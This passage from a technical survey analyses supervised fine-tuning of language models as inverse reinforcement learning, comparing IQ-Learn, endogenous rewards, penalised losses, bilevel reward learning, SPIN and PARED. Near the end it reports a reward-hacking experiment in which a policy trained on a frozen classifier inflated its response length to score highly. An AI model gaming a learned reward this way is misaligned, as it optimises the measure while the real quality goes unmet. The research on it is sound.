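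The conjugate of total variation equals t only when t is between −½ and ½, so the argument requires every reward to lie in that range. Garg and colleagues keep this limit when they treat total variation, and enforce it by bounding the Q-values. Wang and colleagues start their proof with a limit on r but drop it after they swap the minimum and maximum. They also list the conjugate as f\*(t) = t without giving a range. The SFT loss sets no such limit on the ratio between the model's probabilities and the base model's.

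A one-token example shows that the limit matters. Suppose the base model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the demonstrator always answers "yes", and β is 1. Minimising total variation plus the KL term gives a model that answers "yes" 73% of the time. The rewards of the two answers are then ½ and −½, exactly at the limit. SFT has no such stopping point and keeps moving towards 100%. (The difference shrinks as β gets smaller, and at β = 0.1 it is negligible.)

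Without the limit, the linear conjugate corresponds to a distance that is zero if the two distributions agree exactly and infinite otherwise. This is the same as IQ-Learn with no penalty. The two derivations therefore give the same result, which does not depend on total variation.

This also explains why Wang and colleagues find that the pull towards the base model reduces to a constant in the SFT loss. They regard this as a weakness of SFT and propose a lower learning rate to compensate. The pull disappears because an infinite penalty for any mismatch overrides it. With the limit in place, the pull remains, as the 73% shows.

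Wang and colleagues also use the derivation to connect SFT with DPO, where log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] acts as the reward and training raises it for preferred responses relative to rejected ones. They picture a space in which each reward is paired with its optimal policy. SFT moves through that space toward the demonstrations, and DPO moves in the direction from rejected to preferred responses.

The picture is accurate, but it applies to any training method. Every policy is optimal for some reward, so even a model trained on scrambled text stays within the same space. The two methods can also push a model toward different policies in that space. Wang and colleagues split the SFT and DPO data into four parts each and alternated between the two methods. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares two models' responses, fell from 7.0% to 5.1% when SFT followed the first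 round of DPO, from 11.3% to 8.9% after the second, and from 12.9% to 8.4% after the third. They concluded that the two objectives conflict in this setting.

The paper's claim about logits is more qualified than its title suggests. Its theorem equates logits with Q-values only up to a state offset C(s), and the paper states as a separate assumption that this offset usually varies less between texts than the state values do. The SFT loss does not enforce this assumption.

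### A reward inside pretrained models

Pretraining and SFT use the same loss, so an argument based on the loss applies to both. Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that any model trained to predict the next token contains a general-purpose reward, which they call the endogenous reward. Here the demonstrators are all the people who wrote the training text. The paper's IRL objective is IQ-Learn's without the penalty, and one line of algebra turns it into the likelihood of the data, so a trained model's logits solve it.

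They see large practical consequences. Developers could skip training a separate reward model and put their preference data into pretraining or SFT instead. Users could change the standard of judgement by changing the prompt, and developers could use a large model's reward to help train a smaller one. The method would also extend to models that generate images, video or music token by token, where human preferences are harder to collect.

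The logits are only one solution among many, because every choice of state offsets gives another. Chen and colleagues overlook this when they infer that the logits are inherently the soft Q-function from the set of solutions that next-token prediction and offline IRL share. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even complete knowledge of the demonstrator's policy could not recover the true reward, so their first theorem is about comparisons between responses.

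The result assumes that the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some unknown true reward. Let ε be the largest gap between the model's log-probability and the demonstrator's, over all tokens in all contexts, and let H be the response length in tokens. If the entropy weight is one, the probabilities of preferring one response to another under the endogenous and true rewards differ by at most Hε/2. For responses of 500 tokens, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.004. The model would have to be within about 0.4% of the demonstrator's probability for every token, even in texts that nobody has written. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* why such accuracy is hard to reach. A reward model has to generalise from a tiny fraction of the possible texts, and RL moves the policy progressively further from that fraction.

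The assumption about the demonstrator matters more than the size of the bound. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the true reward ranks the responses to a prompt by how likely the demonstrator is to write them. This assumption is a reasonable approximation for experts who write careful answers. For text from the web, it would give a popular misconception a higher reward than a correction few people have written down. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reward itself for false or harmful outputs that fit its learned patterns, and suggest periodic corrections from people or rules.

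The paper also claims that its theory justifies generative verifiers, which are language models given a question, an answer and a prompt such as "Is the answer correct?" The verifier's score is the probability of "Yes", which the paper treats as an endogenous reward for a one-token response. But the total endogenous reward also includes the value of the starting text, which here contains the answer being judged. Two answers therefore have different starting values, which training does not determine and which do not cancel when the answers are compared. The verifier's score agrees with the endogenous reward only if one sets those values to zero.

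Their second theorem compares a model that imitates token by token with one trained further by RL on the endogenous reward. The imitating model's errors can accumulate, and the bound on its shortfall from the demonstrator grows with the square of the response length. For the RL-trained model, the bound grows only in proportion to the length. These are upper limits, so a lower one does not prove that the RL-trained model is better. The RL step in the theorem also has no entropy bonus, so its best policy always writes the original model's most likely response. Searching for that response directly would give the same guarantee without using a reward.

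Li, Xu and colleagues add that a second round of RL would not improve the model further, because the policy from the first round is already optimal for the reward extracted from it.

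## The view that the loss needs a penalty on the implied reward

Wulfmeier and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also started from IQ-Learn but kept its penalty on rewards. For each demonstrated token their loss is

−log π(a|s) + λ(V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s'))²

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The bracketed expression is the token's implied reward with a discount factor γ. The weight λ sets how strongly training pulls that reward towards zero. They call the second term temporal-difference regularisation, after the RL name for a mismatch between the values of successive states.

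They object that SFT trains each token to match the data without accounting for how that token affects the rest of the response. They argue that IRL also matches the states the demonstrator visits. To support this, they split the KL divergence between the model's and the demonstrator's state-action distributions into a state term and an action term. SFT minimizes only the action term.

For text, the part of the loss that matches states adds very little. A state is a prefix, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a divergence between prefixes is a sum of divergences between earlier tokens. Adding the two parts of the loss gives the token at position t a weight of γ^t. Without a discount, the sum is exactly the SFT loss. The new loss therefore differs from SFT because it combines the χ² divergence with an entropy bonus, not because it matches states.

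### Deriving the loss

The starting point is IQ-Learn's matching problem, with λ as the weight on entropy:

min_π χ²(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π), where χ²(ρ_π, ρ_E) = Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E)²/ρ_E

The sum runs over states and actions. The χ² divergence is large when the model often does something that the demonstrator rarely does. Garg and colleagues showed that, written as a search over rewards, this distance amounts to a squared penalty, φ(r) = r − r²/4. The rest takes four steps:

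1. Reduce the problem to one function. IQ-Learn's argument turns it into maximising the demonstrator's average of r − r²/4, summed over tokens, minus the average value of the prompts. Here r = Q(s,a) − γV(s').
2. Rewrite the value of the prompt. Along any response, V(s₀) equals the discounted sum of V(s) − γV(s'), because everything else cancels. The demonstrations begin at the same prompts, so they can supply this average.
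3. Collect the terms without a square. They are r − V(s) + γV(s'), which is Q(s,a) − V(s), or λ log π(a|s).
4. Divide by λ and measure rewards and values in units of λ. The objective becomes log π(a|s) minus λ/4 times the squared implied reward. Changing the sign and absorbing the quarter into λ gives the loss.

(Wulfmeier and colleagues print the convex conjugate of χ² as −t²/4 + t. The square needs a plus sign, since otherwise training would favour large implied rewards. The loss they arrive at has the right sign.)

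Every average in the result is over demonstrations, so the offline version needs no text from the model during training. This saves time because generating text token by token is slow. The derivation also shows that λ is both the weight on the penalty and, up to the factor of four, the weight on entropy in the original problem. With λ = 0 there is no entropy bonus, the best policy copies the demonstrator exactly, and the loss is plain SFT.

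### Computing the penalty

The model's logits are enough to compute the implied reward. Because log π(a|s) is the demonstrated token's logit minus V(s), the two V(s) terms in the formula cancel, and the implied reward is that logit minus γ times the value at the next position. One pass through the network produces the logits at all positions.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, and the demonstrated token is the one with logit 2. The value is log(e² + e¹ + e⁰), about 2.41, so the token's log-probability is about −0.41. If the value at the next position is 1.5 and there is no discount, the implied reward is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.41 + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 0.43. Raising all three logits by 1 would leave the SFT part at 0.41 but increase the implied reward to 1.5 and the penalty to 0.225.

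Wulfmeier and colleagues run a short period of pure SFT before they turn on the penalty, and λ can change gradually during training. They tried values of λ from 0.05 to 1 in their translation experiments.

### The disagreement with the unpenalised view

Li and colleagues use the same identity between rewards, log-probabilities and values but leave out the penalty. Nobody disputes the algebra. Garg and colleagues had already written the penalised loss in terms of Q-values in 2021, for training on demonstrations alone.

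Li and colleagues think the penalty can be dropped because their RL step doesn't need the state values, but Wulfmeier and colleagues think the penalty is what makes the method IRL. Each side is right for some uses of the reward. Anyone who needs the state values, for instance to score unfinished text, has to get them from a penalty or some other rule. The algebra doesn't show whether the penalty also produces a better policy.

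### Where the penalty came from

Piot, Geist and Pietquin penalised the implied reward ten years before Wulfmeier and colleagues did. In *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (2014), they trained a classifier to score the demonstrator's action in each state above all other actions by a margin. If these scores are treated as Q-values, they imply a reward, and Piot and colleagues added its average absolute size to the loss. This penalty favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. They chose it because they expected looking ahead to matter most when rewards are rare. *RIZE* (2025) credits them with representing rewards through Q-functions.

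In their experiments on randomly generated decision problems, the penalty gave a slight advantage over the same classifier without it when demonstrations were the only data. The advantage became large when they added 100 short trajectories of random actions, which gave the learner data on what happens away from the demonstrator's path. Offline training of a language model resembles the demonstrations-only case, where the advantage was slight.

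In *SQIL*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) replaced the margin with the log-likelihood and the absolute value with a square. Their loss has the same form as Wulfmeier and colleagues', except that the penalty also covers the agent's own behaviour. They justified it by saying that behavioural cloning does not in general produce a valid soft Q-function. Every Q-function is valid for the reward Q(s,a) − γV(s'), so this is literally wrong, but the underlying worry is sound because cloning leaves the values arbitrary in states that the demonstrator never visited. The penalty spreads high values from demonstrated states to their neighbours, so an agent that has strayed prefers actions that lead back to demonstrated states.

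A language model cannot return to an earlier state, because its text only grows. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested how much this matters in a small navigation problem where 10% of moves go wrong. They compared the offline method with an online version, which also trains on the agent's own attempts. Online training raised the success rate by more than 11% when the agent could return after a mistake, but the difference was much smaller, and within the uncertainty of the results, when it could not. This result supports using demonstrations alone for text, but it also removes Reddy and colleagues' main reason for the penalty.

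*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) applies IQ-Learn to a language model's logits and adds a backspace action that lets the model delete the last token. Its loss uses the model's own samples as well as the demonstrations, and penalises the implied reward on both. Without the backspace, and as the entropy weight goes to zero, the loss becomes a likelihood loss with less weight on later tokens.

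*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest reason for penalising samples as well as demonstrations. If the penalty covers only demonstrations, the reward that best separates a policy from the demonstrator is proportional to 1 − ρ_π/ρ_E. This reward has no lower limit where the policy goes and the demonstrator does not, which makes training unstable. If the penalty is split equally between demonstrations and samples, the best reward stays between −1/c and 1/c, where c is the penalty's weight.

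A penalty is one way to control the reward away from the data, and the design of the network is another. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, clone the demonstrator first and then use α log [π(a|s)/p(a|s)] as the reward, where p is a prior policy and α the entropy weight. This leaves out the state values, much as Li and colleagues' reward does. Watson and colleagues design the network so that π returns to the prior in unfamiliar states, so the reward there is zero. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to larger models and harder tasks.

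### The reward that the penalty selects

Wulfmeier and colleagues do not calculate which reward their penalty selects or when the penalty reaches zero. The calculations below, which are not in their paper, use the loss without a discount and assume that training can set the value at each prefix freely.

In the earlier tree of two-token responses, the model writes "ac" and "ad" with probability 0.4 each and "be" with probability 0.2. Suppose this policy is fixed and the demonstrations occur in the same proportions. The total reward of a response is its log-probability plus V(x), whatever the other values are. For a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when the two tokens have equal rewards, so the lowest possible penalty is half the average squared total. The best V(x) makes the average total zero. It equals the average of −log π(y|x), the entropy of the response distribution, which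 is about 1.05.

Each token of "ac" or "ad" then earns 0.07, and each token of "be" earns −0.28. No other rewards do as well, so the penalty determines the reward on this tree. Adding an offset of 3 after "a", which makes no difference to SFT, would raise the penalty from 0.04 to about 14.4 (before multiplying by λ).

These numbers match those for the smallest compatible reward when each token is weighted by how often the demonstrator writes it. The two rules give the same result only because the policy is fixed. In training, the penalty also changes the policy, and therefore the reward.

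The penalty also gives V(x) a meaning. If the demonstrated responses to a prompt are equally long, a response's total reward is its log-probability minus the average log-probability of those demonstrations. A total of zero then means the response is about as likely as a typical demonstration, which gives different prompts a common reference point. But complete responses to the same prompt are still ranked by likelihood, so the penalty can improve that ranking only by changing the policy.

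### How the penalty changes the policy

The penalty is zero only if every demonstrated token has an implied reward of zero. The total for each demonstrated response is then also zero, so log π(y|x) = −V(x) for all of them. A zero penalty therefore requires the model to give all demonstrated responses to a prompt the same probability, however often each one occurs in the data.

On the tree, this competes with the SFT term, which favours the demonstrators' own proportions. With λ = 1, the best compromise gives "ac" and "ad" a probability of 0.37 each and "be" 0.26. As λ grows, all three approach one third. The implied reward at the compromise is (1 − ρ_π/ρ_E)/2λ, the form expected from Al-Hafez and colleagues' analysis. A token's reward is positive if the model writes it less often than the demonstrators did, and negative if more often.

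An entropy bonus at each token would instead push the first choice, between "a" and "b", towards even odds, which would make "be" twice as likely as "ac". The penalty pushes the probability of "a" towards two thirds, because two of the three responses start with it. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that their method does better than per-token entropy because it can optimise the entropy of complete responses, and the tree example is consistent with that explanation.

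This kind of diversity can be harmful. Suppose nine out of ten demonstrators answer a question with one token and the tenth answers with another. SFT gives the common answer a probability of 90%, while the penalised loss gives it 87% with λ = 0.1 and 73% with λ = 1. Shifting probability to the rarer answer is good if both answers are good but harmful if the tenth demonstrator made a mistake, and the loss doesn't distinguish these cases. The penalty also doesn't encourage good responses that are missing from the data.

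The penalty's pressure also depends on response length. When two responses share no tokens, each spreads its total reward over its own tokens, so a response of T tokens with total reward R contributes R²/T to the penalty. A total of −20 adds 200 for a two-token response but 0.8 for a 500-token response. Differences in log-probability tend to be larger for long responses, which partly offsets this effect.

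### One demonstration per prompt

Many SFT datasets contain a single response for each prompt. The condition for a zero penalty then holds automatically, since there is no second response to compare with. To reach zero, set the value at each prefix to the negative log-probability of the rest of the demonstration:

V(s_t) = −Σ log π(a_k|s_k), summing from k = t to the end

If "ac" is the only demonstration in the tree, setting V to 0.92 at the prompt and 0.69 after "a" gives both tokens a reward of zero without changing the policy. Because the same construction works for every policy, the penalty does not affect which policy is best, and the minimum is the same as for SFT. The model can still memorise the demonstration by raising its probability towards one.

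A similar difficulty appears in RL with a known reward. In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) considered a squared loss that requires a model's logits to be consistent Q-values. When the reward is zero, the reference model is already the best policy, but its logits violate this requirement because their levels are wrong. Correcting the levels would be enough, but they warn that the updates would probably also move the policy away from the reference. They avoid this by measuring logits and values relative to those of the reference model, so the error starts at zero. An initial period of SFT, which Wulfmeier and colleagues use, does not solve the problem because SFT does not train the levels.

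With one demonstration per prompt, any benefit from the penalty must therefore come from the parameters that all prefixes share. Because a network can't choose each prefix's value separately, it has to predict from the prefix how improbable the rest of the demonstration will be in order to keep the penalty low. Learning to do this may improve the features it uses to choose tokens. Sharing parameters may also restore the pressure towards diversity. If the network gives similar prompts similar values, the penalty is lower when their demonstrations are equally likely, somewhat as if they were several responses to one prompt. Both effects are plausible, but neither follows from the loss alone, and either could just as well distort the policy.

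The offline penalty also leaves part of the reward undetermined, because it covers only demonstrated tokens. The reward for any other token depends on the value of the prefix it leads to. If no demonstration contains that prefix, the penalty doesn't constrain its value unless the response ends there. For a prompt in the training data, the total reward for a complete response is still fixed, because V(x) is the only value left in the sum, but the rewards for individual tokens can vary. For a new prompt, even V(x) depends on how the network generalises. The online version of Wulfmeier and colleagues' method extends the penalty to text that the model has generated, and they used this version to compare implied rewards with measures of response quality.

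## The view that the model must be optimal for a separately learned reward

The penalised loss takes its reward from the model's own logits. Other researchers train a second network as a reward model and require the policy to be soft-optimal for it. Zeng and colleagues present this as SFT's objective plus one constraint. They borrow the idea from discrete choice models, which infer what people value from the options they pick. Researchers first applied these models to perception and urban travel.

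They expect the constraint to help a model generalise, because a model that has learned what the demonstrator was trying to achieve could pursue the same aim in new situations. A model that only copies has no such aim to guide it when a text differs from the demonstrations, and its errors can accumulate over a long response.

### The two-level problem

Let r_φ(x,y) be the score that a reward model with parameters φ gives to a complete response y to a prompt x. The problem is

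max_φ E[log π_φ(y|x)], averaged over the demonstrations

subject to π_φ = argmax_π E_π[r_φ(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The first line, the upper level, is the SFT objective. The second line, the lower level, is the optimality constraint: the policy must be soft-optimal for r_φ relative to the reference model. Training searches over reward models, and each reward model determines its policy through the formula from the first section, written here with its normalising constant:

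π_φ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r_φ(x,y)/β) / Z_φ(x)

where Z_φ(x) adds up the numerator over all possible responses.

Scoring complete responses avoids the ambiguity about state offsets, except for a harmless constant for each prompt. But the reward then no longer shows which tokens deserve credit.

### Training the reward against the model's own samples

Problems with two levels are usually expensive to solve, but this one simplifies. Taking the logarithm of the formula and multiplying by β turns the log-likelihood of a demonstration into r_φ(x,y) − β log Z_φ(x), plus a term that doesn't depend on φ. The quantity β log Z_φ(x) is also the highest reward minus KL divergence that any policy can reach on the prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, use this to merge the two levels into one max-min problem:

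max_φ min_π E[r_φ(x,y) − r_φ(x,y') + β KL(π‖π_ref)]

Here y is a demonstration and y' is a response sampled from π for the same prompt. The reward model widens the gap between their scores, and the policy narrows it while staying close to the reference model.

The max-min problem is the SFT likelihood in another form, so it still minimises the forward KL divergence, even though it looks like the adversarial training that Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, connect with the reverse KL divergence.

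Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, use the objective on a finite dataset D as a surrogate for the objective with unlimited demonstrations. They prove that if rewards lie between 0 and C_r and log π_ref(y|x) is at least C_p, the two objectives differ by at most (C_r − C_p)√(ln(2/δ)/(2|D|)) with probability 1 − δ. The bound has no term for the size of the reward class, so it can only apply to a reward model fixed before seeing the data. Training picks the reward model that best fits the data, so the bound doesn't rule out overfitting.

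The practical algorithm alternates between the two networks:

1. Sample a response y' from the current policy for each demonstrated prompt.
2. Train the reward model to score the demonstration above the sample, by minimising −log σ(r_φ(x,y) − r_φ(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
3. Train the policy by RL on the new reward, with the KL pull towards the reference model.
4. Repeat.

Step 2 uses the standard RLHF loss for reward models, with the demonstration always as the preferred response. The max-min problem has the plain difference in scores, but that difference can grow without limit, so researchers replace it with the logistic function.

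The substitution changes the problem, as a short calculation that is not in these papers shows. If the reward model is flexible enough, the reward that minimises the logistic loss is log [π_E(y|x)/π(y|x)], plus a constant for each prompt. This reward compares the demonstrator with the current policy, so once the two match, it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The reward that solves the two-level problem is β log [π_E(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It compares the demonstrator with the fixed reference model, so it can still differ between responses after the policy matches the demonstrator.

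Suppose the reference model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, the demonstrator answers "yes" 80% of the time, and β is 1. If each step runs to completion, the first round produces a policy that answers "yes" 80% of the time. In the second round, the samples have the same proportions of answers as the demonstrations, so the reward model gives both answers the same score and the policy returns to 50%. Small alternating steps avoid these jumps, but they settle at 67%, between the reference model and the demonstrator, whereas the solution to the two-level problem is 80%.

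Li, Li and colleagues call their version of the algorithm Reward-learning Fine-Tune (RFT). It takes about as long as two runs of SFT plus generating a response to every training prompt, which is roughly as long as RLHF takes. They prove that the smallest squared gradient reached in training shrinks in proportion to 1/√(TK) + 1/T, for T rounds with K reward updates each. In their RFT experiments, however, they trained the reward model once and then the policy once. With T = 1, the second term stays the same however long the reward training lasts, so the theorem doesn't show that the gradient becomes small in the version they tested. Zeng, Liu and colleagues did repeat the rounds, and in their dialogue experiments each round of RL continued from the previous round's policy.

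A separate reward model can also learn from several kinds of data. Zeng, Viano and colleagues describe an extension, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback, that adds the RLHF loss on human comparisons to the upper level. Developers who have both demonstrations and comparisons could therefore replace two training stages with one. Setting the weight on demonstrations to zero gives ordinary RLHF.

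### Self-play fine-tuning

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) derives a related method in a different way. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), an old copy of the model generates responses to the demonstrated prompts, and a new copy learns to distinguish those responses from the demonstrations. The new copy then replaces the old one, and the process repeats.

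Zeng, Viano and colleagues derive SPIN from the two-level problem:

1. Start from the reward step, which depends only on r_φ(x,y) − r_φ(x,y').
2. Solve the formula for the optimal policy for the reward, which gives β log [π_φ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z_φ(x). The second term cancels, as in DPO.
3. Drop the constraint that π_φ is optimal for a reward model, and train the policy π directly.

With π_t for the old copy that wrote y', the SPIN loss is

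−log σ(β log [π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − β log [π(y'|x)/π_t(y'|x)])

This is the DPO loss with demonstrations as the preferred responses. (Zeng, Viano and colleagues describe the match as exact, but their derivation leaves the fixed reference model in the denominators, where SPIN has the previous copy. The two agree in the first round if the reference model is the starting model.)

By dropping the constraint, SPIN gives up only the separate reward class, which might have ruled out some policies. Chen, Deng and colleagues choose β log (π/π_t) as the scoring function so that the best policy for each score is a model they can represent. Every SPIN policy is therefore soft-optimal for its own score, relative to the previous copy.

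Li, Li and colleagues propose a second algorithm that also has no reward network. Its update raises the log-probability of demonstrations and lowers that of the model's own samples. One round of this algorithm is the same as one round of SPIN, and they report that generating fresh samples more often can help.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of update equals the SFT update on average if the samples come from the current model and the loss is the plain difference. A model's probabilities always add up to one, so lowering the log-probability of each response in proportion to how often the model writes it has no net effect, and the samples only add noise to the update.

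Any systematic difference between SPIN and SFT must therefore come from the logistic function or from the samples that an older copy of the model wrote. These samples push the model away from what it used to write. With the plain difference, nothing would limit this push, which is why Chen, Deng and colleagues chose the logistic function. They also prove that their objective reaches its optimum only when the model's distribution equals the demonstrators'. SFT has the same target, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both methods learn the same distribution.

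### When the constraint excludes a policy

The constraint can improve on SFT only if it rules out some policies that SFT could reach. Every policy is soft-optimal for some reward. For a policy π that gives zero probability wherever the reference model does, one such reward is

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

If the reward model can represent every such function, the constraint excludes nothing and the two-level problem has the same solution as SFT.

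Swamy and colleagues prove the corresponding result for preference data. If the reward class contains exactly the sums of token log-probabilities that the policy class can produce, learning a reward and then optimising it gives the same policy as maximising likelihood directly. They note that a similar argument applies to SFT. They add that a reward model cannot contain more information than its training data, and that sampling from the policy creates no new information.

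One exception involves responses that the reference model cannot write. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues reuse. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and the only preference in the data is for the first over the second. DPO's loss depends only on those two, so a policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% minimizes the loss. A policy that is optimal for a reward can never write the third, because it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response, which is zero for the third.

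This matters less for SFT on a language model. SFT would not produce the strange policy, since moving probability to the third response lowers the likelihood of the demonstrated one. A softmax also never gives a response exactly zero probability. If the reference model wrote the third response once in a million times, a reward 15.3β higher than the first response's would produce the 10% and 90% split. With β = 0.1, that is a difference of about 1.5.

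A limit on the size of the reward does exclude policies. If rewards must lie between 0 and R, the policy can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of e^(R/β) from the reference model's odds. Li, Li and colleagues use such a limit in the example they offer in favour of their method. There are three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the only demonstration is y₃. The best permitted reward is R for y₃ and 0 for the others, so y₃ gets a probability of e^(R/β)/(2 + e^(R/β)) and the others get 1/(2 + e^(R/β)) each. (The paper prints a numerator of 2 for y₁ and y₂, with which the probabilities would add up to more than one.)

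| R/β | Probability of y₃ | Probability of y₁ and of y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| No limit (same as SFT) | 1 | 0 |

Li, Li and colleagues see this as an advantage because a pretrained model presumably has useful knowledge that one demonstration shouldn't erase. That is reasonable, but the effect comes entirely from the limit on R. A developer could get the R/β = 2 policy without a reward model by stopping SFT when y₃ reaches 79%. The limit also protects y₁ and y₂ equally, even if one is a good answer and the other is nonsense.

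Reward networks usually have no such limit, and their architecture doesn't restrict them much either. Swamy and colleagues describe the standard practice of taking the same network as the policy and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single score. In the dialogue experiments, Zeng, Liu and colleagues start both the policy and the reward network from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model. Any effect the constraint has there comes from what such a network learns from limited data, not from what it could represent.

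For many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one. Swamy and colleagues propose that a network may therefore learn a simple rule for judging answers from fewer examples than it needs to learn to write them. RL would then search only among policies that are optimal for simple rules. They find less evidence against this explanation than against the alternatives they considered, though most of their work concerns preference data.

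Demonstrations make the hypothesis harder to rely on. In preference data, both responses typically come from the same model, so the difference between them has a good chance of reflecting quality. With demonstrations, one response comes from the demonstrator and the other from the model. Sun and van der Schaar warn that a reward model may learn to recognise the author, for example from a preferred verb or a response format. Checking for such a habit may well be the simplest rule that separates the two sets of responses, so a bias towards simple rules could make the reward worse.

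Their remedy is to leave the demonstrations out of reward training. They fine-tune a model on the demonstrations and train a classifier to separate its responses from those of the initial model, so both sets of responses come from closely related models. The reward is the classifier's logit. For a perfect classifier, this equals log [π_SFT(y|x)/π_init(y|x)], which anyone can compute directly from the two models. Li, Vu and colleagues use the same reward, but with a half-trained checkpoint in place of the initial model. A trained classifier can improve on this reward only if its errors are helpful, for example if it ignores differences that are hard to learn.

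Training on the model's own samples may have another benefit. SFT needs a demonstration for every prompt, but the RL step needs only prompts. For summarisation, Zeng, Liu and colleagues had 10,000 demonstrations and took their prompts from all of TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. A reward model that generalises well could train the policy on posts that no demonstration covers. It also identifies which of the policy's current responses look least like demonstrations. Both benefits require the reward model to score text outside the demonstrations accurately.

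### A reward limited to a few readable features

The restriction is strict and easy to see in a method from July 2026, Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations (PARED), by Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. PARED reduces each response to eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from a fixed language model with 27 billion parameters
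- the shares of five topics, which a statistical model of word use assigns
- the length in tokens

A logistic classifier learns to separate demonstrations from the policy's responses using 44 quantities, which are these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is log D, where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a response is a demonstration. The policy step is RL on this reward with a KL penalty towards a reference model, as in the lower level of the two-level problem. The upper level differs because PARED trains a classifier instead of maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations.

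The main experiments use demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote for two audiences, adults and children. One policy serves both, but each audience has its own classifier, so the same feature can have more weight for one audience than for the other. A developer can see the difference in the coefficients.

Here the constraint rules out many policies. If two responses to a prompt have the same eight numbers, they get the same reward, so an optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. For example, two answers might give different dates for a battle but have the same length, topics and scores. PARED would not change the odds between them even if every demonstration had the right date, whereas SFT would learn the right date.

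Wiliński and colleagues state that the classifier can do no better than chance exactly when the policy's averages of the 44 quantities match those of the demonstrations. A policy could meet this condition with text that is very different from the demonstrations in every other way. They accept this limit in return for a reward that people can inspect.

The restriction also brings in knowledge from outside the demonstrations. The demonstrations determine only how the classifier weights the features, while the judgement of what is helpful or harmless comes from the scoring model. Any improvement over SFT could therefore come partly from that model rather than from information in the demonstrations that SFT missed.

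A small reward class does not prevent reward hacking. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues trained the classifier once, froze it, and used its reward to train a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters. The classifier had learned positive weights on length, 2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children. The model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, a randomly chosen demonstration scored higher than a randomly chosen response from the model only 7.6% of the time.

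In a matching run, they kept retraining the classifier on the policy's recent responses. The average response stayed near 648 tokens, and demonstrations scored higher than the policy's responses about 54% of the time, close to chance. Length was still one of the classifier's features, but retraining could reduce the weight on length once the policy's responses became too long.

The frozen run pushed the policy towards the optimum for a learned reward, as the lower level requires, but moved it away from the demonstrations. Being optimal for a reward is useful only if the reward still fits the demonstrations after the policy has changed, and the upper level is there to maintain that fit. Training the reward once and then optimising it, as Li, Li and colleagues did with RFT, leaves out that correction. Retraining also has a drawback, because the classifier has less to separate as the policy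 approaches the demonstrations, so better imitation produces a final reward that distinguishes less between responses.

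## The views that imitation needs no learned reward

The penalty on implied rewards and the two-level method both use a reward in training to correct a weakness in plain imitation. Some researchers doubt that maximum-likelihood training has this weakness. Others agree that SFT generalises poorly, but they attribute this to how it weights its updates and correct the weighting without learning a reward.

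### The argument that errors compound

During SFT, a model only continues text that a demonstrator began. When it generates a response on its own, one wrong token can lead to a prefix unlike any in the training data, where further mistakes are more likely. Wulfmeier and colleagues give this as a reason to consider training objectives other than likelihood, especially for long responses.

Suppose a model goes wrong on one token in 1,000 while it is still on the demonstrator's path. Each correct token earns one point, and a mistake forfeits all the remaining points. A 500-token response then loses 107 points on average and a 1,000-token response loses 368, so doubling the length more than triples the loss. When a response is unlikely to contain a mistake, the average loss is about εH²/2 for an error rate of ε and a length of H tokens.

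Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate the argument in terms of n, the number of demonstrations. Let L be the model's average error rate on the demonstrator's prefixes, H the length of a response in tokens, R the largest total reward a response can earn, and |Π| the number of policies the network can represent. Leaving out constants, the model's shortfall in reward is at most R × H × L, and L is at most log|Π|/n. If each token can earn up to one point, R equals H, and the number of demonstrations needed to keep the shortfall below a given level grows with the square of the length.

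The classic remedy is to let the learner act, then ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached. DAgger, the best-known such method, replaces R in the bound with μ, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. When recovery is easy, μ is small and the requirement grows only in proportion to the length.

### The reply for likelihood training

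Foster and colleagues show that a model trained with the SFT loss can do much better than the older bound suggests. For a demonstrator who always gives the same response to a prompt, they prove that

shortfall ≤ 4R × D², where D² = Σ (√π(y|x) − √π_E(y|x))²

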